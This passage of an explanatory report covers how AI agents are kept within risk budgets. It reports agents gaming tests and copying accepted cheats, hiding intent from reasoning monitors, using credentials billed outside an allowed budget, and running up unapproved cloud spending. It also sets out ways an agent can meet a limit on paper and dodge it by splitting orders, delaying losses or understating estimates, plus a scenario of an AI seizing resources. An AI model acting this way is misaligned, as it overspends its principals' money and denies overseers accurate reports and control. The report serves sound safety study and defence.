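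The shield could do little for PCPO because it mostly chooses among actions the policy already favours. In type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose levels more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues suspect that emergency meals caused sudden rises. In the same group, the shield lowered PPO-Lag's rate of low-glucose events from 17.4% to 9.4%, which still left many dangerous lows. The forecasts also lengthened a test from 2–11 seconds to 84–434 seconds. That delay matters little when the agent decides every five minutes, but it could rule out the method for faster tasks.

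A simpler shield with fixed rules and no forecasts took about 30 seconds but often did harm. It reduced PPO-Lag's low-glucose events in type 1 patients but raised its high-glucose events from 2% to 14%, so time in range fell. The forecasting shield uses recent readings to infer how a patient differs, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make its forecasts wrong. A similar shield for the purchasing agent might detect slower deliveries, but it would have no sign that a supplier was about to disappear with a deposit.

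### From small gambles to astronomical ones

A change in stakes is especially hard to test, because no firm can let an agent practise with losses large enough to ruin the firm. The closest evidence comes from work on a different problem. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future AI that has goals its developers didn't intend and a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources if it rebels. If the AI cared only about its average gain, humans would have to offer it more than half of those resources to cooperate. If each extra dollar were worth much less to the AI than the last, a small payment would be enough. In one worked example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

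Developers could afford to train this preference only on small gambles, but they would need it to hold for enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it choices with astronomical stakes. It could choose a safe "Cooperate" option, which offered a good chance of a moderate prize, or riskier options, which offered a smaller chance of a far larger one.

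| Training method | How it works | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions two or three options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Software adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

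The preference carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in other models. It also carried over in part to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. A separate model, trained to score answers, ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

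Even the best-trained models chose the risky option about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An agent that chose safely 70% of the time would have only a 17% chance of making five independent choices safely.

Changing how a question is asked can also undo the training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of these methods on four larger models and then changed the test. In some versions, the model had to act through a software tool or divide a sum freely instead of picking from a menu. Without the menu, the trained models often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole sum on the gamble.

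The researchers compared these methods with *character training*. They gave one copy of a model a description of a risk-averse agent, then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would to open-ended situations instead of menus of gambles. They trained twelve versions of each model this way. On the altered tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods, though picking the best of twelve inflates the scores for character training. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious whenever a gamble was only slightly worth taking. So which training generalises best seems to depend on the model.

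### Why a cautious preference is not a limit

Both studies trained for *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which the agent values an amount of money *x* at −e^(−α*x*), with α set to 0.01 per dollar. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth about $38 to the agent. Because the agent's choices don't depend on how much money it already has, they are easy to reward correctly in training.

That is a defect when an agent has to keep to a budget. Suppose the purchasing agent had this attitude, with the same α per euro, and could repeatedly take a bet with even odds of gaining €50 or losing €20. It would accept every time. After about 1,000 bets, it would have lost €10,000 on the losing ones, and the furniture maker's budget doesn't let profits cancel losses. The agent would also refuse a contract with a 1% chance of losing €1,000, however much it stood to gain, even if it had used none of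 its budget.

A risk budget also differs from Forethought's proposal in that it protects the principal's money and the principal can change it at any time. Forethought's proposal concerns resources that the AI itself controls, and training fixes the AI's attitude to them.

Risk aversion and compliance with a risk budget both have to hold with large sums after being learned with small ones. The results for risk aversion suggest that developers should expect this to happen only in part. Compliance with a limit might hold better, because comparing a possible loss with a stated number works the same way at any scale. This is a guess, since neither experiment included a limit.

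### Planning for the worst case

One remedy is to require the agent to meet its limit in every set of conditions that the developer considers plausible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to this approach, calls the collection of plausible transition probabilities an *uncertainty set*. In a *robust* constrained Markov decision process, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines it, the policy maximises its worst-case reward and has to meet each limit even under the worst transition probabilities in the set. For a cost with limit *d*, this means

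highest expected total cost under any probabilities in the set ≤ *d*

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats training as a contest between the agent, which improves its policy, and an imagined opponent, which picks the most damaging probabilities from the set. Lagrange multipliers turn the limits into penalties, as in ordinary constrained training.

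This protection reduces the agent's reward. In the earlier example, a cautious action earns 1 and a bold one earns 3. Suppose the bold action may now lose 40 thousand euros, while the limit on the average loss is still 10 thousand.

| Chance that the bold action loses 40 | How often the agent may be bold | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Between 40% and 60% | 42% | 1.83 |
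| Anything up to 100% | 25% | 1.50 |

If the true chance is 50%, the agent in the last row uses only half its limit. If the true chance is 70%, the agent in the middle row exceeds its limit, because the guarantee covers only the conditions in the set. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against fraud if the developer leaves fraud out of the set, but including every conceivable fraud may produce an agent that never buys anything.

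A simpler option is a *safety margin*, where the developer trains the agent to a tighter limit than the real one. With a training limit of 8 instead of 10, and a 50% chance of loss, the agent would be bold 40% of the time and earn 1.80. It would stay within the real limit as long as the chance of loss was no more than 62.5%. But the developer still needs some idea of how large the shift could be to choose a margin. The 50-step job could require a margin of €10,501, which is more than the whole budget.

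The developer can also vary the conditions during training, for example by changing the return fee or supplier reliability from run to run. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of varied training have mainly measured whether agents keep earning reward, not whether they keep to their constraints. The limit also has to apply to each set of conditions separately. If conditions were pooled, the agent could offset excess risk in some with lower risk in others, as it could if budgets were pooled.

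### Adjusting while the agent works

An agent can check as it acts that it still has a safe option, rather than prepare for every condition in advance. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to get past obstacles with a filter that stays on after training. Before each movement, the filter predicts whether the robot could still stop without a collision. If it couldn't, the filter changes the command as little as possible.

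In simulated environments that differed from those in training, combining a filter with a policy that had learned how the filter altered its commands raised the robot's success rate by up to 42 and 61 percentage points over two recent methods. In the environment that differed most, the robot succeeded 61.4% of the time. When the researchers kept the filter but stopped the policy from learning how it altered commands, that rate fell to 6.2%. Adding a good filter to a policy that hasn't learned to work with it may therefore achieve little. On two real courses, the full method still failed about a quarter of the time.

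Another option is to adjust the limits as conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compares agents in conditions that keep drifting. Agents without constraints earned high rewards but committed many more violations. Agents with fixed constraints committed fewer violations but remained vulnerable to strong drift. Combining three adjustments led to the fewest violations: changing the safety requirements as conditions changed, acting more cautiously when conditions changed faster than the agent could adapt, and turning the overall limit into limits on individual steps.

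An agent can also keep learning in the new conditions, as SOOPER does with a cautious policy to fall back on. Wendl and colleagues showed that the method can start from a policy trained on recorded data or one that uses camera images. But the cautious policy has to be safe in the new conditions too. For example, buying from established suppliers would not be safe if one of them was about to go bankrupt.

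### After the next update

Further training can change an agent even when the conditions it works in stay the same. Networks that learn a new task often lose what they learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tested whether this happens to safe behaviour by training agents to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then training them further on a lake with the holes in different places.

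| Further training | Safe runs on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old lake | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

These are averages over ten repetitions. In a second game, where agents collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones, every method kept all runs on the old task safe. But after ordinary training or training with the penalty, the agents would have chosen a dangerous action in about 7% of the situations where one was possible. They didn't enter those situations during the test. An agent can therefore become less compliant after an update and still complete every test run safely.

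SafeAdapt prevents this in three steps:

1. It lists every situation in which some action is dangerous, along with the safe actions there.
2. It calculates a range for each of the network's parameters within which the agent provably chooses a safe action in all of those situations.
3. After each training update, it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the edge.

The guarantee covers only the old task, and a policy within those ranges may not be able to do the new one. On a larger, 64-square lake, the agent did slightly worse on the new task than agents trained without the restriction. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which nobody could write for an agent that reads emails and negotiates with suppliers.

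For language models, the evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues found more deliberate rule-breaking in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.1, but these are separate releases, so further training may not be the only cause of the difference. Dhoot and colleagues found that training models to be risk-averse also unintentionally made all four models prefer immediate rewards. A developer who trains the purchasing agent to negotiate better prices should therefore repeat its budget tests afterwards, even if the budget and instructions haven't changed.

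## How can an agent meet a limit on paper and still defeat its purpose?

An agent can pass every budget test, before and after each update, and still cause losses far larger than its principal meant to risk. Training acts only on the cost signal, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid losses that the signal doesn't measure.

Training can push an agent towards losses that the software doesn't count. Suppose a purchasing agent can save €3,000 by using either of two suppliers. The first causes an average loss of €1,000, which the software counts, and the second causes an average loss of €4,000, which it misses. With a penalty of 1 per euro of counted loss, the agent scores 2,000 for choosing the first supplier and 3,000 for choosing the second. If the developer doubles the penalty to make the agent more careful, the score for the first falls to 1,000 while the score for the second stays at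 3,000. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the agent can learn to choose the second supplier without intending to deceive anyone.

### Where losses escape the count

The simplest gap arises when the firm checks each order separately. If orders that could lose less than €500 don't count against the budget, an agent can place forty orders that could lose €450 each without using any of it, although together they could lose €18,000. The firm can close this gap by keeping a running total that includes every order, however small.

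An agent can also delay a loss until the next budget period. Suppose it holds timber that it will have to sell at a €6,000 loss. If its monthly budget counts losses only at the time of sale, the agent can pay €500 to store the timber until next month. This month's record then shows no loss on the timber, but the firm loses €6,500 in total. Charging the expected loss to the budget on the day the agent buys the timber removes the advantage of waiting.

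Sometimes a third party bears the loss. If the agent cancels a custom order after a small workshop has bought the materials, and the contract allows free cancellation, the workshop loses €5,000 at no cost to the firm. The agent may also cause harm that nobody measures, such as by sharing customers' order histories with a supplier to get a discount. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm helps only with the kinds that someone thought to list.

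An agent that can delegate work to other agents can also shift its losses to them. If the firm runs five agents with budgets of €10,000 each, the purchasing agent can ask whichever one has budget left to place its riskiest order. Charging the loss to the agent that made the request would prevent this. *RSIGym* (2026) reports a small real case involving a resource budget, in which Claude Opus 5 found credentials billed outside its budget and used them to send 15 requests to other AI models, costing about $0.06, before the researchers stopped the run.

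If the agent estimates what each order could lose, low estimates leave it more room to act, so training can reinforce them. For a €40,000 order, reporting a return fee of 2% instead of 10% cuts the charge against the budget from €4,000 to €800. Even when the agent estimates honestly, picking the option with the lowest estimate tends to understate the loss. Suppose ten suppliers would each cause an average loss of €1,000, and the estimates are typically off by €300 in either direction. An agent that picks the supplier with the lowest estimate will use only about €540 of its budget on average, while the firm loses an average of €1,000.

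### Leaving the worst cases uncovered

Even when the software counts every loss correctly, the agent can exploit the way the limit is defined. A VaR limit caps the chance of a large loss but not its size. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational investor would respond to one. Their investor can buy investments that pay out in any chosen state of the market, and picks a final wealth *W* to

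maximise E[*u*(*W*)] subject to P(*W* ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α

without spending more than the starting wealth. Here *u* is the value the investor places on each level of wealth, and α is the permitted chance of ending below the floor.

Suppose an investor has €100 and the market may turn out good, poor or terrible. A promise of €1 in the terrible state has a 4% chance of paying out, so it pays €0.04 on average. It costs €0.12 today, three times that amount, because money is especially valuable in a crash. The investor cares about percentage gains and losses. If there is no limit, the best choice is to divide the money in proportion to the chances, with €80 spent on promises that pay in the good state, €16 on the poor state and €4 on the terrible one.

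| State | Chance | Price today of €1 in that state | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a VaR limit | Wealth with a limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | €0.64 | €125 | €117 | €111 |
| Poor | 16% | €0.24 | €67 | €90 | €90 |
| Terrible | 4% | €0.12 | €33 | €31 | €60 |

The VaR limit in this example allows at most a 5% chance of ending below €90. The investor responds in three steps:

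1. The poor state is too likely to ignore, so the investor raises wealth there to €90. This costs €21.60 instead of €16.
2. The terrible state has only a 4% chance, and protection against it is the most expensive, so the investor leaves it uncovered.
3. The extra €5.60 has to come from the other two states. Wealth in the terrible state falls from €33 to €31, so the largest loss grows.

Basak and Shapiro prove that when the limit binds, an investor of any wealth or risk tolerance leaves the worst states uncovered, and those states have a total probability of exactly α. In their numerical examples, shortfalls below the floor in those states were 1% to 10% larger than they would have been with no limit. The increase is modest, but it matters more to a principal that the limit did not reduce the largest losses.

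Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead. In the last column of the table, this limit caps today's market price of all shortfalls below €90 at €3.60. Leaving the terrible state uncovered would now break the limit, so the investor buys partial protection and ends with €60 there. In many of their examples, the worst-state shortfall was two to ten times as large under a VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. Their measure is close to expected shortfall (also called CVaR), but it counts every shortfall below a fixed floor and weights it by market prices.

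A purchasing agent trained under a VaR limit could learn the same pattern. It might pay for return rights on routine orders, which often go slightly wrong, and recover the cost by cancelling the warehouse's fire insurance.

Basak and Shapiro's main model applies the limit only to wealth at the end of the period. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) recalculates it continually, as trading firms do. The investor in this model always takes less risk than one with no limit, and extreme losses become less likely. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the problem also shrinks when prices can jump suddenly. The furniture maker could likewise recalculate its agent's risk after every order, but when the risk rises, the agent can't recover a non-refundable deposit the way an investor can sell shares.

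### When the decision-maker doesn't bear the loss

The investor in those models suffers from every loss, but a bank trader who loses billions may lose only a job and a bonus, because the money is the bank's. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) shows that a CVaR limit can completely fail to restrain someone who hardly minds extreme losses.

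Suppose an agent has a 95% CVaR limit of €10,000 and can earn fees by guaranteeing other firms' debts. Each of these guarantees exactly meets the limit:

| Chance of having to pay | Payment | Average loss | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €50,000 | €500 | €10,000 |
| 0.1% | €500,000 | €500 | €10,000 |
| 0.01% | €5 million | €500 | €10,000 |

If the market pays more per euro of average loss for protection against rarer disasters, the fee rises with each row. The chance that the agent suffers any consequence falls. An agent for which losing €5 million is no worse than losing €50,000 will therefore prefer the last row, and would choose an even rarer disaster if it could. Armstrong and Brigo prove that when the price per euro of average loss rises without bound, a CVaR limit doesn't reduce the best result such an agent can achieve. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends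 the argument beyond CVaR.

This applies to trained agents whenever the penalty for a loss stops growing at some size. Several of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues tested cap the penalty for exceeding the budget. Such a cap is harmless when the budget limits steps, but it would be dangerous if the budget limited debt guarantees.

Checking the limit continually also helps in some cases. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) find in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* that a strict enough limit, applied at every moment, restrains a trader who can only buy and sell the underlying asset. The limit fails again if the trader can use derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing short-lived bets that each pass the check. So the kinds of contract an agent may sign can matter as much as the size of its risk budget.

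### What banks did under such limits

Bank regulation provides evidence of how people respond to a limit that depends on their own estimates. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies rules under which a bank calculates its own 99% VaR, and its regulator multiplies that figure by at least three to set the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. To discourage low estimates, regulators count the days each year on which losses exceed the reported VaR. The multiplier stays at three for up to four such days and rises to four for ten or more.

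The penalty for underreporting risk can be smaller than the benefit. With a capital multiplier of 3, a bank that reports a VaR of €8 million instead of €10 million needs €24 million of capital instead of €30 million. If breaches later raised the multiplier to 3.5, the bank would still need only €28 million, although it would also face closer scrutiny.

Begley and colleagues examined 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009, although their overall average of 0.54 looks like good compliance. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Raising capital is most expensive for weak banks, so they had the most to gain from a low VaR estimate.

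A bad risk model could also produce breaches in a crisis. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared banks on either side of the fifth breach, where scrutiny and the multiplier first increase. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model is unlikely to get suddenly worse at the fifth breach, but its incentives change there because it has already incurred much of the penalty. A purchasing agent that incurs one fixed penalty for exceeding its budget would have a similar reason to stop being careful afterwards.

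### When the budget is nearly gone

An agent's attitude to risk can also change before it reaches the limit. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a running balance. Gains add to the balance, losses reduce it, and the run ends when it reaches zero. The agent never experiences a loss larger than the balance, so it counts each result as

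max(−balance, actual gain or loss)

In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a person satisfied, and the person leaves if total satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts when the balance is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Gain 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
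| Moderate answer | 90% gain 10, 10% lose 20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% gain 10, 5% lose 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one turn left, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, because a loss of 100 takes only the 10 it has left and the person bears the rest. With a low balance and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail instead, because ending early would forfeit all its later gains. In this example, the switch from gambling to caution comes somewhere between 100 and 200 turns left. With a large enough balance, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which is best on average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that all three behaviours can arise in an agent that simply maximises its expected total.

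Increasing the penalty for the worst result doesn't help in this model. An agent with a balance of 10 counts the loss as 10 whether the detailed answer might lose 100 or 1,000. The principal has to increase the reward for an action that can't produce the worst result. If every available action could produce it, the principal may have no way to rule it out. Making the agent plan further ahead can also stop it gambling, but may make it too cautious.

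The researchers tried a similar choice on five language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had $1 and could take a guaranteed $1 or an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game ended if its money ran out. With three rounds, gambling first gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting safely. All three reasoning models gambled when told to think as long as they needed, and played safe when told to answer quickly. The two other models played safe, as did all five with ten rounds. These were single prompts that asked for the highest expected return, so they show that models can find the gamble but not how often deployed agents would take it.

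Gains don't refill a risk budget as they do this balance, but the same incentives appear if training ends a run at the limit. Suppose the purchasing agent has €1,000 left in its budget and is considering an order that would save €500 but has a 5% chance of exceeding it. On the 3rd, the agent could still save €20,000 over the rest of the month. Accepting the order would lose it €1,000 of those savings on average, so it refuses. On the 29th, with only €2,000 of savings still to come, the average loss is €100 and the agent accepts, although the possible loss to the firm is the same on both days.

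If the only penalty for going over budget is a fixed one, the agent also has no reason to limit the size of an overrun. Suppose one order has a 10% chance of losing €1,500 and another has an 8% chance of losing €50,000. If they save the same amount, the agent prefers the second, although its average loss is €4,000 instead of €150. The developer can correct this by making the penalty equal to the whole loss, including any part that appears after the run has ended.

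Basak and Shapiro found a related effect. Late in the period, when their investor might still reach the floor if the market recovered, the investor held more shares than someone with no limit would. If many investors followed the same rule, their buying would make share prices more volatile in falling markets.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's way around a limit may spread to others that can see its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

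When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted also increased cheating, from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. When agents could see in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents may have learned a method as well as a norm from the record, since it contained working code for a test that honest code always failed. Warnings from honest teammates worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents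 still cheated when the warning came afterwards.

The habit did not always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

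None of the agents had a budget, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that purchasing agents would learn from one another to split orders or hide losses. But it does give the furniture maker a reason to be careful with shared purchase histories. If one agent splits an order to avoid a check and the software records every part as "approved", other agents may take the record as permission to do the same.

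### Defences and their limits

Better measures remove some of these incentives. Armstrong and Brigo suggest a limit under which each extra euro of loss counts for more than the last. If losses were squared, for example, the guarantee with a 0.01% chance of losing €5 million would use up a hundred times as much budget as the one with a 1% chance of losing €50,000. They show that even a mild version can restrain traders who don't bear their own losses. But someone still has to know whether the chance of disaster is 0.01% or 1%, and the measure does nothing about losses that fall on others.

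A principal can also forbid the activity that creates the risk. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2019) estimates that American banks had large trading exposures to the stock market before the Volcker Rule restricted such trading, and reduced them afterwards. The banks still had exposures to credit and currency risk, so a ban needs to cover each important source of loss.

Audits compare what the agent charged to its budget with what the firm eventually lost. For the furniture maker, audits should cover each order until the last refund or bankruptcy, even if that takes a year, so that the agent gains nothing by delaying losses. Audits work best on frequent losses. A guarantee that fails once in 10,000 months will almost certainly look free of risk. Audits of the firm's accounts also miss what the small workshop lost.

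Even repeated breaches can be hard to interpret. *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, published by Global Trading, reports that repeated breaches raised the bank's multiplier to 3.5, while bankers blamed market turbulence caused by tariffs. An automatic penalty avoids having to settle the cause, but it also punishes honest estimates in a bad year.

The penalty for concealing a loss has to exceed the penalty for admitting it. Begley and colleagues draw on an economic theory of self-reporting in which an offender weighs the certain penalty for confessing against the possible penalty for getting caught. If audits catch one hidden overrun in five, the penalty for hiding an overrun must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it. A large penalty for reported losses therefore makes honest reporting harder to obtain.

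This theory leaves out a difficulty that training adds. The developer can penalise only the concealment that a monitor detects, so training also rewards concealment that the monitor misses. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues made a monitor of the model's written reasoning part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. The furniture maker's developer could keep some audits out of training so that the agent never learns to evade them. Those audits would show that the agent hides losses, but using them to train the agent to stop would also teach it to evade them.

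## What should be enforced outside the agent?

If training can teach an agent to hide losses from a monitor, the furniture maker has good reason to keep its €10,000 limit somewhere the agent can't change it, such as in the software that releases payments. That software could work in three ways:

- An *alert* tells someone when recorded spending or losses pass a set level.
- A *cut-off* stops the agent when recorded spending or losses reach the limit.
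- A *reservation* sets aside the loss an action could cause before the action happens, and refuses the action if that amount doesn't fit in the remaining budget.

Suppose the purchasing agent has €1,000 left and tries to place an order that would lose €6,000. With an alert, the owner finds out after the loss, and the agent may have placed more orders by then. A cut-off stops further orders, but the firm is already €5,000 over its limit. Only a reservation stops the order before it goes out, because alerts and cut-offs respond to losses that have already happened.

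### Stopping too late

*Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that a user ran up $30,141.33 in charges for Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in April 2026. The user had turned on Cost Anomaly Detection, an AWS service that sends alerts about unusual spending. In August, AWS (2026) announced that the service now covers models from other companies, which suggests that it had not covered Claude before. The service still only sends alerts and does not stop the spending.

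In another case, the operator had set no spending limit. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that had full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist computer network. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large servers, then ran its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

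An AWS budget might not have helped much, because AWS checks budgets against billing data that can be 24 hours old. InfoQ recommends monitoring requests, which AWS logs within minutes, and barring agents from renting large servers. A ban blocks the rental when the agent attempts it, but an agent limited to small servers can still rent too many of them.

Cut-offs can also overshoot by a wide margin. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) set a one-cent ceiling in a company's own test, but the software stopped the runs only after estimated usage had reached about 48 and 40 cents. The company's protocol had called this mechanism a reservation, so a principal shouldn't rely on the label. A large company can absorb a late stop, but the furniture maker can't. Amazon's overspent AI budgets, including the one in The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, came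 to less than 0.1% of one month's sales.

### Sixty-three overruns and six tools

Khan took the 63 overruns in *Token Budgets* from public bug reports on 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent lost $235 in four days. The most common cause was an agent repeating a failed call. Other causes included software with no way to set a budget and agents that delegated work to several other agents at once. Two raters agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact counts for each cause are unreliable.

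Khan found no case in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people rarely file bug reports about overruns that didn't happen. In the comparison of tools, which is better evidence, Khan gave an agent a task that made it retry repeatedly, set a two-cent cap, and ran each tool 30 times.

| Tool | What it limits | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps | 30 of 30 |
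| CrewAI | Iterations | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen | Turns | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost tracker | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM proxy | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's Token Budgets | Dollars, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

The thirty runs of each tool were almost identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per tool. But Khan's software also stayed within its cap in 160 other runs that varied more. A four-line Python counter did just as well on a single agent when it used the same cost estimates, so the protection comes from reserving the money before the call, not from the particular product.

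Reservation can set aside far more money than needed because the software has to allow for the longest answer the model might give. By default, it set aside about six times the actual cost on average. It can also set aside too little, because some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the caller pays for but can't cap. Khan treats reservation as only a secondary safeguard for those models. The right amount is even harder to estimate for expenses that, unlike tokens, have no published price, such as a deposit with a hinge maker.

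### A ledger for losses

Mohammadi applies reservation to losses by keeping a ledger outside the agent, which charges each action its cautiously estimated residual loss. The ledger supports three operations. *Reserve* sets the charge aside, *confirm* records it once the action has gone through, and *cancel* returns it if the action doesn't happen or someone successfully reverses it. For the furniture maker, which has already lost €2,000 on timber, the ledger might look like this:

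| Event | Reserved | Recorded | Left of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber goes back for a fee | €0 | €2,000 | €8,000 |
| Agent asks to pay the hinge deposit | €7,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Agent asks for an order that could lose €3,000, and the ledger refuses | €7,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| If the deposit goes through (confirm) | €0 | €9,000 | €1,000 |
| If the hinge maker turns the order down (cancel) | €0 | €2,000 | €8,000 |

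The agent doesn't classify its own actions or decide how much of the risk budget each one uses. Software outside the agent does both, based on the tool and the details of the request. If it can't identify an action, it deducts the highest amount that might apply. This removes the agent's incentive to give low estimates, but whoever sets the amount for each kind of action now has to estimate the risk accurately.

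Mohammadi tested the idea on the simulated fleet of fifty procurement agents, whose owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure. Each run lasted 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, a price alert made every agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase. With only individual caps of $50,000 an order and a limit on how often each agent could buy, the fleet broke the owner's limit in all 300 runs. With the shared ledger, it never did. The gap grew with the size of the fleet:

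| Agents | Exposure with individual caps | Exposure with the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times, or $12 million | About 0.48 times |

The ledger's result barely changes with the number of agents, because the ledger always charges a purchase about twice its average loss.

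Splitting a transfer didn't get round the ledger either. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual cap, the caps let all of it through and exposure reached 3.9 times the limit. The ledger let through only $459,000, however small the pieces. Mohammadi also tried a *circuit breaker*, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the limit. With it, the fleet ended at 1.03 times the limit when losses were reported instantly, and at 2.2 times when the reports arrived fifty steps late.

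The ledger failed when it charged the wrong amounts. When it charged half the correct amount, the fleet broke the limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When it charged four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through. Overcharging is safer because an owner would notice the blocked purchases at once. When agents passed off final transfers as refundable, $1.0 million got through and 77% of runs broke the limit.

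Correlated losses, which broke the limit in 59% of runs, are also a problem of charges that are too low. Raising the charges as soon as the shared event begins would solve it, but the software has to detect the event very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still broke the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the event. In practice, the charges have to allow for such an event before it happens.

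The ledger also blocks good purchases. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the burst, and once the budget ran out, ordinary work stopped until the next period. Letting a human approve up to fifty exceptions restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of recorded exposure. An attacker who can't take the money might still tie up the budget with reservations, so reservations need to expire.

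All these results come from a simulation with prices that Mohammadi constructed. The simulation did not test refunds or the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. It is good evidence that a shared ledger controls the total when the charges are correct, but it offers little help in setting those charges.

### Checking each step against what remains

A shield can turn the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. Tomashevskiy divides what is left by the number of steps to go:

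limit for this step = remaining budget ÷ remaining steps

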